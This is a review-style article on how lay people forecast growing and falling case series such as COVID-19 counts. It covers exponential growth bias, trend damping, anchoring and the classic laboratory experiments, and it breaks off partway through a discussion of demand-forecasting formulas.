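# How lay people extrapolate short epidemic case series: forecasts of COVID-19 counts and their typical errors

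## Short case series and the ways of continuing them

A judgemental forecast is one that a person makes by judgement, without a statistical model. Psychologists have studied how people extend growing series of numbers since the 1970s, and in 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic made this almost a daily habit outside the laboratory. News outlets and health agencies published counts of confirmed cases, and readers with no training in epidemiology had to judge where they were heading. In online experiments that recreated this situation, researchers showed people a few weeks of counts, asked how many cases there would be some days or weeks later, and compared the answers with the actual counts. Many answers were far too low, some were too high, and researchers still disagree about how people arrive at them.

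### What the forecaster sees

A case series is a row of counts at regular intervals, and the forecast horizon is the time between the last count and the date being forecast. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures related to COVID-19*, showed each participant three weekly counts from a real but unnamed country and asked for the counts in weeks four and five. Fansher, Adkins and colleagues (2022), in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, gave Americans five weekly counts for the United States (68, 319, 2,183, 19,367 and 96,968, the last from 27 March 2020) and asked for the totals three, six and nine days later. Because the counts were a week apart and the forecast dates three days apart, even participants who spotted the weekly multiple had to convert it.

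The kind of count people see also matters. A cumulative count is the number of all cases reported so far, so it cannot fall unless the data are corrected. An incident count is the number of new cases in one period, which can rise or fall. The American participants had to forecast cumulative totals, and in the first study 400 of the 1,198 recruits gave at least one forecast below the total already reached, mostly under 1,000 cases. Fansher and colleagues attributed this to misunderstanding and dropped those people from the analysis, so the published averages leave out a third of the sample. Many of those excluded may have been thinking of new cases.

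Both kinds of count include only reported cases, so they depend on how much a country tests as well as on how many people are ill.

### Why early counts multiply, and why they stop

King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, give the standard account of early growth. If each infected person passes the disease to two others on average, in a population where everyone is still susceptible, one case leads to two, those two to four, and those four to eight. Epidemiologists call this average, here two, the basic reproductive number. This growth is exponential, meaning that the count is multiplied by the same number, the growth factor, in every period. The time the count takes to double, called the doubling time, therefore stays the same however large the epidemic gets.

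Growth with a fixed doubling time is counterintuitive. King and colleagues imagine a single drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool, with the number of drops doubling every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5 per cent full, and a minute later it overflows.

*The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* gives a formula for the same process. While infections are substantial but recoveries and deaths are still negligible, the number infected at time *t* is *I*(*t*) = *I*₀e^(α*t*), where *I*₀ is the starting number and α is the rate at which infected people infect others. The doubling time is ln 2 / α, so α is about 0.1 per day for an outbreak that doubles every week.

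Early epidemic growth slows as people catch the disease and become immune, because each infected person then meets fewer people who can still catch it. Social distancing, quarantine and vaccination further reduce the average number of new infections per case, and the epidemic shrinks once that number falls below one. In simple models, immunity alone brings the number down to one when a fraction 1 − 1/*R*₀ of the population is immune, where *R*₀ is the basic reproductive number. If *R*₀ is two, that fraction is half the population.

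Three or five early counts may fit an exponential very well without showing when growth will slow, because that depends on things outside the series. In the eleven days between the first and second studies by Fansher and colleagues, many American states began ordering residents to stay at home. Someone who expected those orders would have had good reason to lower their forecast slightly.

### One series, five continuations

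Suppose the counts for three successive weeks are 100, 200 and 400. Here are five ways to continue the series.

| Way of continuing 100, 200, 400 | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead | Ratio of slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 400 | 400 | 400 | undefined |
| Straight line from the last step | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Exponential with half the growth on a log scale | 566 | 800 | 1,131 | 1.41 |
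| Last value plus half of the exponential increase | 600 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2 |
| Full exponential | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2 |

The straight line is linear extrapolation: the last step added 200 cases, so every later week adds 200 more. The full exponential doubles each week because the data did. The weakened exponential also multiplies by a constant, but the constant is the square root of two, about 1.41, which makes the doubling time two weeks where the data had one. (On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, its path climbs half as steeply as the data.)

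Two weeks ahead, the straight line and the weakened exponential both give 800. A person who forecasts 800 could expect the epidemic to add 200 cases a week indefinitely, or to keep multiplying but more slowly than it has. A researcher who asked only for the count in two weeks could not tell which view the person held, although by ten weeks the first leads to 2,400 cases and the second to 12,800. The full exponential reaches about 410,000 by then. The one-week forecast has a similar problem, because a forecast of 600 could come from following the straight line or from starting at 400 and going halfway to 800.

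Researchers need at least two forecasts from each person to compute a measure such as the ratio of slopes, which Banerjee and colleagues use. This ratio is the increase from the first forecast to the second, divided by the increase from the last known count to the first forecast, over periods of equal length. It is 1 for a straight line and equals the growth factor for an exponential, so it is 2 for a series that doubles each period. Banerjee and colleagues compute the ratio for both the forecasts and the actual counts that followed, and test whether the two differ. If the ratio for the forecasts is above 1 but below the ratio for the actual counts, the forecasts curve upwards, but less than the epidemic did.

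The ratio measures only the shape of a forecast, not its level. Someone who answers 410 and then 430 has a ratio of exactly 2, which is a perfect score for shape, but the forecasts are far too low. The fourth row of the table shows a milder case, with the right curvature but numbers that are still much too low. Group averages can also mislead. If half the participants extend the series as a straight line and half as a full exponential, the average forecasts are 700 and 1,200, with a ratio of 1.67. The participants then appear to use a weakened exponential, although none of them did.

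How a forecast should be labelled also depends on whether the series counts cumulative or incident (new) cases. If the toy series is cumulative, the increase of 200 in the last step is that week's incident count. The straight-line forecast of 600, 800 and 1,000 then means 200 new cases every week, which on a chart of new cases would be "repeat the last value". A flat forecast of 400, 400, 400 means a steady epidemic if the counts are incident, but no new cases if they are cumulative.

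### Two benchmarks

Researchers judge whether a forecast is too low by comparing it with either the count that later occurred or a curve fitted to the data shown. For early epidemic data, that curve is usually exponential. The two benchmarks agree only while growth continues at the same rate.

Suppose a lockdown slows the toy outbreak and the next three weekly counts are 620, 790 and 900. The straight-line forecaster now looks very accurate, despite having ignored the most obvious feature of the data. The full-exponential forecaster continued the series faithfully but overestimates the final week's count by a factor of more than three.

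Something like this happened in the American data. The last count shown in the first study, 96,968, was five times the one before. Growth at the same weekly rate for nine more days would have brought the total to roughly 770,000. The real total on 5 April was 341,000. The average forecast was 270,000, about 21 per cent below the real total and about 65 per cent below the projection. Fansher and colleagues score forecasts mainly against the outcome, but they also fitted exponential curves to the five counts in each study. The average error against those curves was about 52 per cent in the first study and 30 per cent in the second, so failure to foresee lockdowns does not fully explain the participants' inaccuracy.

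The fitted curve is probably the fairer test of how people extrapolate, because nobody can predict next month's policy from five numbers. However, well-founded caution counts as an error under this test. Neither benchmark can distinguish a person who has no feel for exponential growth from one who understands it and expects it to stop.

Banerjee and colleagues make errors comparable across series of very different size by dividing the shortfall (the real count minus the forecast) by the real increase since the last count shown. A perfect forecast scores 0, a repeat of the last value scores 1, and an overshoot scores below 0. If the toy series kept doubling, the straight-line forecaster would score 0.5 one week ahead and 0.67 two weeks ahead, so the error grows with the horizon even though the forecaster's method stays the same. Banerjee and colleagues describe the denominator as the largest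 error a participant could make, but this holds only if nobody forecasts a fall or overshoots wildly, and some people do overshoot that much.

### Why the mean and the median part company

A forecast of a cumulative count has a lower limit (the last value) but no upper limit, so a participant can be a few hundred cases too low or several million too high. If nine people forecast 700 and a tenth forecasts 40,000, the median is 700 and the mean is 4,630, which is far from all ten forecasts.

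Banerjee and colleagues showed participants some series from an early phase of the outbreak, in which the true counts averaged 1,540 in week four and 9,189 in week five. The median forecasts were 521 and 1,081. A few enormous answers pushed one of the early-phase means above the true count, so for that forecast the same participants seem to underestimate drastically if judged by the median and overestimate slightly if judged by the mean. They used the median for the rest of their analysis.

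Fansher and colleagues kept the mean as their average but removed any forecast more than ten times the last count shown. Most forecasts in their first study were below one million, but four participants went as high as 40 million. A long tail of high forecasts remained after the exclusions. In their second study, in April 2020, the mean forecast nine days ahead was 752,000, above the true total of 678,000, yet they estimated that about 51 per cent of participants had forecast too few cases. A mean above the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the typical person overestimated, and any comparison between experiments has to start by checking which average each one reports.

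### Names for the errors

The best-known name is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast an exponential process grows. The term comes from laboratory work that began long before COVID-19. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) use the economists Stango and Zinman's definition, a "pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Is my visualization better than yours?*, an analysis of how graphs affect the bias, likewise describes people as thinking that infections rise by a constant amount in each interval. Both definitions include a cause, that people extend the series in a straight line. This is only one explanation for the observed underestimate, and the toy series has at least two others. It is safer to use the term for the underestimate and leave the cause open.

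One of those other explanations is that the forecaster anchors on the last value, starting from the latest count (400 in the toy series) and adjusting too little for the trend.

Trend damping means forecasting a flatter trend than the one in the data, so forecasts are too low when counts are rising and too high when they are falling. One reason people might do it is that real growth tends to level off eventually.

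Falling counts help distinguish linear extrapolation from damping the trend or staying close to the last value, because all three habits lead to underestimates when counts rise. Suppose weekly new cases are 400, 200 and 100. Continuing the exponential decline gives 50 the next week. A straight line from the last step gives zero, and then an impossible minus 100 a week later. Someone who damps the trend might forecast about 70. Forecasts of a falling series should therefore be too low if people extrapolate linearly, and too high if they damp the trend or stay close to the last value.

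Under-reaction and over-reaction are more neutral terms. They mean forecasting less or more change than the chosen benchmark, whatever the reason. The same forecast can be both, depending on the benchmark. If the toy outbreak slows and the next count is 620, a forecast of 700 is an over-reaction relative to the outcome but an under-reaction relative to the fitted curve.

### How much research there is

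There are few experiments on infectious disease. Berg and colleagues published a protocol for a systematic review of them in October 2022. Their database searches in January 2022 returned 585 records, or 365 without duplicates. They read 50 papers in full and kept 11, which they describe as 11 experiments and one cross-sectional survey, so one paper presumably contained two studies. They judged the methods and outcome measures too varied for a meta-analysis and planned to submit a narrative summary to a journal in June 2023. As of December 2026, the finished review does not seem to have appeared.

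Newer studies have made the count out of date. For example, *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation* (2023) tests whether people forecast case numbers better when they work in several short steps or get feedback on their errors. *Visualization Lessons from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reviews some of the same research, but focuses on how the public reads charts. The protocol's scope is also narrow. Berg and colleagues searched for terms such as "exponential growth bias" and "misperception of exponential growth", and excluded studies of biases unrelated to exponential growth, giving anchoring as an example. A review with these criteria would include the evidence that people underestimate epidemics but omit much of the research on anchoring that might explain why.

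## Number series in the laboratory before COVID-19

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published *Misperception of exponential growth*, apparently the first experiment on how people extend an exponential series. They showed people figures for growing processes such as pollution and asked them to predict a later value. A typical series from this research, for the years 1971 to 1975, is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Apart from rounding, each number is 2.72 times the one before, so the correct forecast for 1980 is 22,026. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar warned that many of their readers would find that figure hard to believe.

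### A multiplier that is too small

Participants' answers were far too low, and Wagenaar and Sagaria described them with a formula that researchers still use. The growth factor of the series is e^*b*, where *b* is the exponent (1 for the series above). A correct forecast multiplies the last value by e^*b* once for every year ahead. Participants answered as if they were multiplying by αe^(β*b*) instead.

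The number β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. A β of 1 is correct, and with a β of 0 the speed of growth makes no difference to the answer. An extra multiplier, α, is applied however fast the series grows. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, while α was 1 or a little more.

With α at 1, these values imply that someone who saw the numbers would forecast about 402 for 1980, less than 2 per cent of the correct answer, and someone who saw the graph would forecast about 181. Fansher and colleagues later found the same advantage of tables over graphs with COVID-19 counts. The shortfall also grows with the exponent. If the series had multiplied by only 1.65 a year, the same β of 0.20 would have given a forecast of 14 per cent of the correct value.

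People who forecast rising series better mostly had a higher α, meaning that they gave larger numbers for all series. Their β, or sensitivity to how fast a particular series was growing, was hardly higher. Experience also affected forecasts mainly through α.

### Worse than a straight line

The table shows why these findings don't fit the description that people think in straight lines. Its last two rows use a β of 0.20, with α at 1.1 and 1 respectively.

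| Way of continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exponential | 403 | 1,097 | 2,981 | 8,103 | 22,026 |
| Straight line from the last step | 241 | 334 | 427 | 520 | 613 |
| Same multiplier each year, 1.34 | 199 | 267 | 359 | 482 | 648 |
| Same multiplier each year, 1.22 | 181 | 221 | 270 | 329 | 402 |

Adding another 93 every year gives 613 by 1980, which is a better forecast than 402, so some of these participants would have done better by extrapolating linearly.

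The straight line and the constant multiplier of 1.34 give similar values for 1980, but a straight line requires the yearly multiplier to shrink, from 1.63 in the first year to 1.18 in the fifth. In some early experiments, people forecast one year at a time and used the same multiplier at every step. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), called this the most direct evidence that people use "the correct rule but the wrong parameters".

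They divided the task into two stages: spotting the rule behind the numbers and applying it to produce new ones. Because β was the same whether people went year by year or jumped straight to the final year, they attributed the error mainly to the first stage. That can't be the whole explanation, because Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found that people still underestimate the spread of an imaginary epidemic when they are told its growth rate and so don't have to work it out.

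Later authors have often described the early findings in terms of straight lines. Berg and colleagues cite the early literature to support the claim that non-experts assume growth is linear. Stango and Zinman use the word "linearize" in their definition of exponential growth bias, but the formula they examined is Wagenaar and Sagaria's with α fixed at 1, which gives a curve that is still exponential but grows too slowly.

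The economists Levy and Tasoff proposed a newer formula, which Schonger and Sele present alongside the older one. In their model, a person's forecast is a weighted average of the true exponential and a straight line that adds the first period's growth again in every later period. For a starting value *κ*, a growth rate *ρ* and a weight *w* on the exponential, the forecast after *t* periods is *wκ*(1 + *ρ*)^*t* + (1 − *w*)*κ*(1 + *ρt*).

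The two formulas differ most at long horizons. If a count doubles every week, someone who averages the linear and exponential forecasts will always predict at least half the true count. Someone who uses only half the exponent will predict 18 per cent of the true count after five weeks and 3 per cent after ten.

Levy and Tasoff's formula fits the series in the table poorly. Even a person who puts no weight on the exponential would forecast about 1,420 for 1980 if they started at 148 and knew that the index grows by 172 per cent a year, more than twice what the typical values of α and β imply. The formula seems better suited to people who know the growth rate, such as borrowers who know their interest rate, than to people who have to work it out from a row of numbers.

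### Series that fall

Timmers and Wagenaar looked for a way to present exponential growth that ordinary people could grasp. Their idea came from Tversky and Kahneman, who had found that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 much better than the same product written from 1 upwards, because the first few multiplications already suggest a large result. Many growing quantities can likewise be expressed as shrinking ones. Population growth can be shown as a fall in square miles per person, and rising prices as a fall in the amount of petrol a dollar buys. The decreasing version of the pollution series is 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, and the correct forecast for five years later is 3.

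Thirty-five students at Utrecht received a booklet of 21 falling series. They had 30 seconds for each and were told to use intuition instead of formal mathematics. One group forecast the value for 1980. The best quarter of their forecasts were about right, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, roughly three times the usual figure for rising series.

One series started at 25,000 and fell by 39 per cent a year, reaching 3,383 in 1975. The correct forecast for 1980 was 278, and the median forecast calculated from the fitted values was about 440, too high by a little over half. For a rising series with an exponent of the same size, a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would give a forecast about seven times too low. The starting values ranged from 1,000 to 625,000, but the size of the numbers made no systematic difference.

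The other group estimated when each process would reach a given level, and the right answer was always 1980. Their answers were even more accurate, with third quartiles of 1980, 1982 and 1982 for the three sizes of starting value.

The forecasts for falling series also tested whether people extrapolate in a straight line. For the series that started at 25,000, a straight line extended from the last step drops below zero in the second year, whereas the median forecast was above the correct value. Timmers and Wagenaar therefore rejected linear extrapolation as an explanation for their results with numbers. They seem to be right about the steeper series, but the slowest declines are less clear. For a series that starts at 1,000 and falls by about 10 per cent a year, the fitted median is about 340, below the correct 407 and close to the 318 that a straight line gives.

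Timmers and Wagenaar also claimed that any polynomial fitted to a falling series would exaggerate the decline. (A polynomial is an equation built from powers of time, such as the square, used in a quadratic, or the cube. A straight line is the simplest polynomial with a slope.) The claim is wrong for quadratics. The quadratic through 400, 200 and 100 continues with 100, 200 and 400, far above the exponential's 50, 25 and 12.5. Falling series therefore provide evidence against straight-line extrapolation but not against every polynomial, although many people seem unlikely to forecast such a rebound.

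Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that rising series were much harder because people look at the differences between numbers as well as the ratios. In the rising pollution series, the correct answer is about 150 times larger than any number shown, so people can do reasonably well only by picking a large number more or less regardless of the growth they have seen. In a falling series, the answer must lie between zero and the last value. They compare the rising task to a strength test with a 1,000-kilogram weight, which makes everyone look equally weak because nobody can lift it.

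The results with graphs were different. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students 72 graphs, each with one rising and one falling curve, and asked which curve would reach the edge of the graph first. Both would reach it at the same moment. In half the graphs the rising curve got steeper while the falling curve flattened out. The other half were mirror images, so the rising curve flattened out while the falling curve got steeper. Timmers and Wagenaar didn't ask for forecasts from the graphs because, for a falling series, forecasts of 148 and 3 look the same on an axis that runs into the thousands.

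The students picked the flattening curve 67 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between the two halves. Direction therefore mattered less than whether the sharpest bend was already visible. Timmers and Wagenaar accepted that people who extend curves in a straight line would make this mistake.

The straight-line account fits extrapolation from graphs better than extrapolation from numbers. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people with scatterplots and found that their linear extrapolation was precise and largely unbiased.

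### More numbers, lower forecasts

In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether 128 psychology undergraduates at Leiden would underestimate growth less if they were given more observations. They described the same stretch of growth with three numbers (3, 20, 148), five (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148), and did the same for three faster-growing series. Students had 20 seconds to say what value the process would reach if it continued for the same length of time again.

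The experiment also tested a rival theory by the psychologist Gregory Jones, who had suggested that people continue a series with the simplest polynomial that passes through all the numbers. For 3, 20 and 148, that polynomial is a quadratic. The increases are 17 and 128, so the second is 111 larger than the first. A quadratic keeps adding 111 to the increase, which makes the next two increases 239 and 350 and the next two values 387 and 737. Longer series need polynomials with higher powers, which climb faster, so Jones's theory implies that people who see more numbers will make higher forecasts.

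Wagenaar and Timmers expected the reverse. They thought people judge growth by glancing at the first few differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as more numbers fill the same stretch.

| Numbers shown, from 3 to 148 | Simplest polynomial | Straight line from the last step | Students' forecasts (from the fitted formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 737 | 404 | about 790 |
| Five | 2,625 | 520 | about 440 |
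| Seven | 4,035 | 580 | about 310 |

The correct answer was about 8,100 in every case. Students gave lower forecasts when they saw more numbers, and across the four series, forecasts from three numbers were about three times as high as those from seven. The polynomial matches the students' forecasts well when they saw three numbers but badly when they saw five or seven. Extending the last step in a straight line also puts the forecasts in the wrong order, because that step is steeper when the numbers are closer together. The number of years the series was supposed to cover had no significant effect.

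Wagenaar and Timmers had already found that people made worse forecasts when they observed growth more frequently, even when it was presented without numbers. That work included three experiments they published in 1979 as *The pond-and-duckweed problem*. If the effect extends to epidemics, people who see daily counts should give lower forecasts than people who see weekly counts for the same month.

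The fitted values give less support to the idea that people use the correct rule. β was −0.09 with three numbers, 0.07 with five and 0.03 with seven, so students took almost no account of how fast the series was growing. The change was in α. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that a few widely spaced numbers give people a general feeling that "it is going to be a large number" without making them any more sensitive to growth.

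With five numbers, for instance, the formula puts the typical forecast at about 3 times the last value for the slowest series and 3.5 times for the fastest, while the correct multiples were 55 and 602. The exponent in the data therefore has almost no influence on the forecast. People seem to anchor on the last value and apply a standard increase to anything that seems to be growing fast, rather than extrapolate exponentially with too small an exponent. The year-by-year forecasts do suggest that people compound this increase, so their forecasts can be exponential in shape even if the growth factor has little to do with the series they were shown.

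Jones continued to defend polynomials. Keren (1983) had used Wagenaar's methods and formula to study cultural differences in the misperception of exponential growth. In *Perception of inflation* (1984), Jones argued that the formula was inappropriate and that a polynomial accounted better for Keren's results. The Leiden experiment is evidence against the version of Jones's theory that it tested, but not necessarily against every version, since people might use a simple polynomial that does not pass through every number. The choice between a polynomial and an exponential matters for long-range forecasts, because any exponential, even one with a small exponent, eventually overtakes any polynomial.

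### From pollution indices to epidemics

These experiments isolate extrapolation by removing most of what a person would know about a real outbreak. Each series grew by a constant factor, whereas the five American counts that Fansher and colleagues used grew from week to week by factors of 4.7, 6.8, 8.9 and 5.0. It isn't obvious which of those factors a sensible person should use to forecast later counts.

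The students in the early experiments also had no news to draw on, such as reports that a government was about to act or that hospitals in the next region were filling up. They had half a minute or less for each series, and their answers had no consequences.

The largest difference is that the experimenters ruled out any slowdown. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value that a process would reach if it went on "uninhibited", and Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen if nothing stopped the trend. Each question therefore had one correct answer, which made errors easy to measure, but the scoring penalised anyone who doubted that pollution could really multiply 150-fold in five years. Fansher and colleagues accept that this kind of doubt may be a reasonable strategy in an epidemic.

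## Why forecasters flatten trends

People forecast too little change even when a series climbs in a straight line, so trouble with exponential growth can't be the only reason for low forecasts. In *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals*, Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) gave 350 MBA students 18 graphed series that varied in trend and randomness. They compared the students' forecasts with a simple regression, which extends a straight line fitted to the data. The students' forecasts were below the line for rising series and above it for falling ones. Lawrence and Makridakis thought that this trend damping "appears to reflect a good deal of common sense".

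Other psychologists have mostly treated damping as an error caused by a mental shortcut. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested this explanation in three online experiments with more than 2,300 participants.

### Under-adjustment, context and adaptation

The usual explanation is that people anchor on the last value and adjust too little from it, which Harvey and Reimers call under-adjustment. People seem to do something similar when there is no trend. Reimers and Harvey (2011), in *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting*, varied how closely each value in a series resembled the one before it. Participants noticed the difference, but even when the values were independent, they forecast as if one high value made another more likely. If such a series averages 350 and ends at 400, the best forecast is 350, but a typical answer is somewhere between the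 two. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2019), in *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy*, found the same tendency with real annual hurricane counts, and it was stronger when a line joined the points.

Experimenters may also create damping by mixing their series. In most earlier studies, each person forecast from several series, some rising and some falling. Someone who is unsure how steep a series is may lean towards the average of the trends they have seen, which is roughly flat in a balanced mix. If they give the current trend a weight of three quarters and the average a weight of one quarter, they will forecast a rise of 6 for a series rising by 8, and a fall of 6 for one falling by 8. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but it would make damping a product of the experiment's design. Harvey and Reimers call it a context effect.

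They favour adaptation as the explanation, meaning that people have learned from experience how real trends behave. A population of size *N* that grows without limit at a rate *r* adds *rN* in each unit of time. In logistic growth, the standard model of growth with limited resources, it adds *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*), where *K* is the largest population that the environment can support. The two curves are almost indistinguishable while *N* is small relative to *K*, but the logistic curve later bends and levels off. Animal populations, tumours and the spread of new technologies often follow S-shaped curves like this, and the cumulative count in a single epidemic wave roughly does too.

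Harvey and Reimers also cite evidence from statistical forecasting. In 1985, Gardner and McKenzie compared two versions of a standard method on 1,001 real series. One extended the current trend, and the other gradually flattened it. Flattening improved the forecasts at longer horizons, and a later comparison on 3,003 series gave the same result. People who flatten trends may therefore be doing what a good statistical method does.

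The three explanations have different implications for shallow trends. Someone who adjusts too little will damp a shallow trend less than a steep one but will never make it steeper, whereas someone who leans towards an average or typical trend will exaggerate any shallower trend. Harvey and Reimers call this exaggeration anti-damping.

### Curved series

In the first experiment, Harvey and Reimers analysed forecasts from 662 people they had recruited through the web. Participants played an adviser to a company and looked at 20 graphs, each showing sales over 50 periods. They clicked on each graph to forecast the next eight periods, then saw the actual values and a score.

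The height of each curve, in pixels, was 50 + 300(*x*/50)^*k*, where *x* is the period. The curve flattens as it rises when *k* is below 1, is straight when *k* is 1, and gets steeper when *k* is above 1. Every curve reached 350 pixels at the last observation. Harvey and Reimers added random noise to the points, with a standard deviation of either 3 or 10 pixels.

One group saw a shallow set of curves (*k* = 0.2, 0.4, 1, 1.5 and 2) and another saw a steeper set (*k* = 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2 and 2.25). Both sets included the curves with *k* = 1.5 and 2, so Harvey and Reimers could check whether the other curves in a set affected forecasts for these two.

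People forecast higher values for a curve when they saw it among steeper curves than when they saw the same curve among shallower ones, and the difference grew the further ahead they forecast. In the shallow set, people damped the curves that were getting steeper but anti-damped the two that were flattening out, forecasting them too steeply. More noise made both errors larger. Under-adjustment does not easily explain any of these results, because a person who starts from the last value of one series has no obvious reason to be influenced by another series or to overshoot.

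The slopes suggest that context isn't a full explanation either. At the last observation, each curve is rising by 6*k* pixels per period, so the average slope is about 6 in the shallow set and 10.5 in the steep set. The straight line in the shallow set also has a slope of 6, and as we would expect from a context effect, people neither damped nor anti-damped it consistently. But in the steep set, people damped the curve with a slope of 9, even though it was shallower than average.

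A simpler explanation for the results with curves is that people drew straight lines. A straight line through the recent points ends up above a curve that is flattening and below one that is getting steeper. To rule this out, a researcher needs series that are already straight.

### Straight series

The second experiment used eight straight lines, with slopes from 0.6 to 6.2 pixels per period. One group saw the five shallowest and another saw the five steepest, so two lines were again in both sets. The 299 British participants received reward points worth about a dollar, and the most accurate tenth received twice that. Harvey and Reimers kept 243 people in the analysis and measured the average slope of their forecasts.

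| Slope shown | Shallow set, little noise | Shallow set, more noise | Steep set, little noise | Steep set, more noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.20 | | |
| 1.4 | 1.77 | 1.87 | | |
| 2.2 | 2.32 | 2.28 | | |
| 3.0 | 2.80 | 2.78 | 3.03 | 3.51 |
| 3.8 | 3.34 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
| 4.6 | | | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| 5.4 | | | 4.95 | 4.53 |
| 6.2 | | | 5.42 | 4.89 |

With noisy data, people doubled the slope of the shallowest line and cut the slope of the steepest by about a fifth. For the line with a slope of 3.0, they forecast a slope of 2.78 when the other lines were shallower and 3.51 when the others were steeper. Only the second forecast differs reliably from the true slope. Neither under-adjustment nor straight-line extrapolation can explain why people exaggerate a straight trend.

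These errors are small on the screen. Over eight periods, doubling a slope of 0.6 pixels per period moves the final forecast by about 5 pixels on a graph several hundred pixels high. People also responded fairly well to the slope they saw. With little noise, each extra pixel of slope in the data added about three quarters of a pixel to the slope of the forecasts. With more noise, it added about 0.6 pixels in the shallow set and 0.4 pixels in the steep set.

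People may also have brought expectations with them. A slope of 4.6 was exactly the average of the steep set, so leaning towards the average should not have changed it. When there was little noise, people still damped it to 4.15.

### One series per person

In the third experiment, each person saw only one series and made eight forecasts, so they could not shift their forecasts towards other series. The series was a flattening curve (*k* of 0.2), a straight line or a steepening curve (*k* of 1.5), and it either rose or fell. Harvey and Reimers removed participants with extreme forecasts, which left 965 of the original 1,265.

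People clearly damped the straight lines and the steepening curves, so context cannot be the only cause of damping. They slightly anti-damped the flattening curves. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect a typical amount of growth or decay, damp trends steeper than this and exaggerate shallower ones.

The evidence for anti-damping depends on which forecasters Harvey and Reimers exclude. It disappears when they keep all 450 people who saw a flattening curve, and the effect is barely statistically significant when they remove only the most extreme forecasters. The other series show damping in both analyses.

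Straight-line extrapolation could also explain the small reversal, because the average forecasts in this experiment showed little sign of curving. If someone draws a line through the first and last of the final 21 points, ignoring noise, their eighth forecast will be about 3 pixels above the flattening curve and 11 pixels below the steepening one. Straight-line extrapolation would not explain why people damped the straight lines, but under-adjustment would. A defender of the older explanation could therefore say that people adjust too little and are also influenced by other series when there are any. Adaptation explains more of the results with a single idea, but the experiments don't rule out this combination.

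Later results have not strengthened the case for anti-damping. Reimers and Harvey (2022), in *Bars, lines and points*, again showed each person only one series. In one experiment 1,069 people forecast from rising series, and in another 1,063 forecast from falling ones. The shapes included a flattening curve and a fairly shallow straight line, and Reimers and Harvey report damping in every condition. They base this on a graph comparing average forecasts with the trend lines, not on a separate test for each shape. Their flattening curve (*k* of 0.4) was also rising twice as fast at its end as the one in the 2013 experiment, so the typical slope that people expect could lie between those two slopes. Even so, the only evidence for anti-damping without any influence from other series comes from one shape in one experiment.

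Forecasts can be low for reasons other than damping. In the same work, people forecast lower values from bar charts than from points or lines, whether the series was rising or falling. Damping would have raised their forecasts for falling series. News charts of daily COVID-19 cases often used bars, which may have lowered readers' forecasts slightly, regardless of the trend.

### Falling series and unwelcome quantities

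Earlier studies reviewed in Theochari's *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience* (2013) found that people flatten falling trends more than rising ones. In *Going up–going down*, O'Connor, Remus and Griggs (1997) found that people tend to expect a falling series to turn around but are much less likely to expect this of a rising one.

Most of these studies asked about quantities that people want to go up, such as sales and profits. Forecasters might be optimistic, might expect managers to do something about a decline, or might just have seen more rising series than falling ones. To separate these possibilities, Harvey and Reimers told half the participants in their third experiment that the graph showed a company's profits and the other half that it showed its losses.

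Forecasts averaged about 2.5 pixels higher for profits than for losses, and the difference grew with the horizon, so people took account of whether the quantity was welcome. The experiment couldn't show whether they were optimistic or expected somebody to act. Harvey and Reimers suggest repeating it with things nobody can control, such as volcanic eruptions. The usual asymmetry between rising and falling series did not appear. For straight lines, people damped the rising ones slightly more.

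COVID-19 cases are unwelcome and governments act to reduce them, and both facts would lead people to make lower forecasts. Lower forecasts add to damping when cases are rising, but they counteract it when cases are falling and could even reverse it.

### The same adjustment in steep, shallow and noisy series

Suppose a forecaster always adds 50 to the last count, which is 400, and so predicts 450. If the earlier counts were 100, 200 and 300, the trend points to 500, and the predicted rise is only half the expected one. If the earlier counts were 340, 360 and 380, the trend points to 420, and the predicted rise is two and a half times the expected one. If the series is noisy and has hovered around 350 for months, the final 400 is probably a chance high. The best forecast is then about 350, so even repeating the last value would be an over-reaction.

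Because the forecaster does the same thing with every series, a researcher who tested only steep series would conclude that people under-react, while one who tested only flat series would conclude that they over-react.

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, found a version of this with series that had no steady trend. Students forecast demand for a product, period by period. Temporary shocks moved demand for one period only, while permanent shocks changed its level for good. The best forecast in this situation is the previous forecast plus a fraction, α, of the latest error (the difference between actual demand and what the forecaster had expected). If *c* is the size of the permanent shocks and *n* the size of the temporary ones, the best fraction is

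α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/*W*)), where *W* = *c*²/*n*².

Without permanent shocks, α is 0, and a forecaster who knows the average level should ignore the latest surprise. With permanent shocks of 40 and temporary shocks of 10, α is 0.94, so nearly all of the surprise will last.

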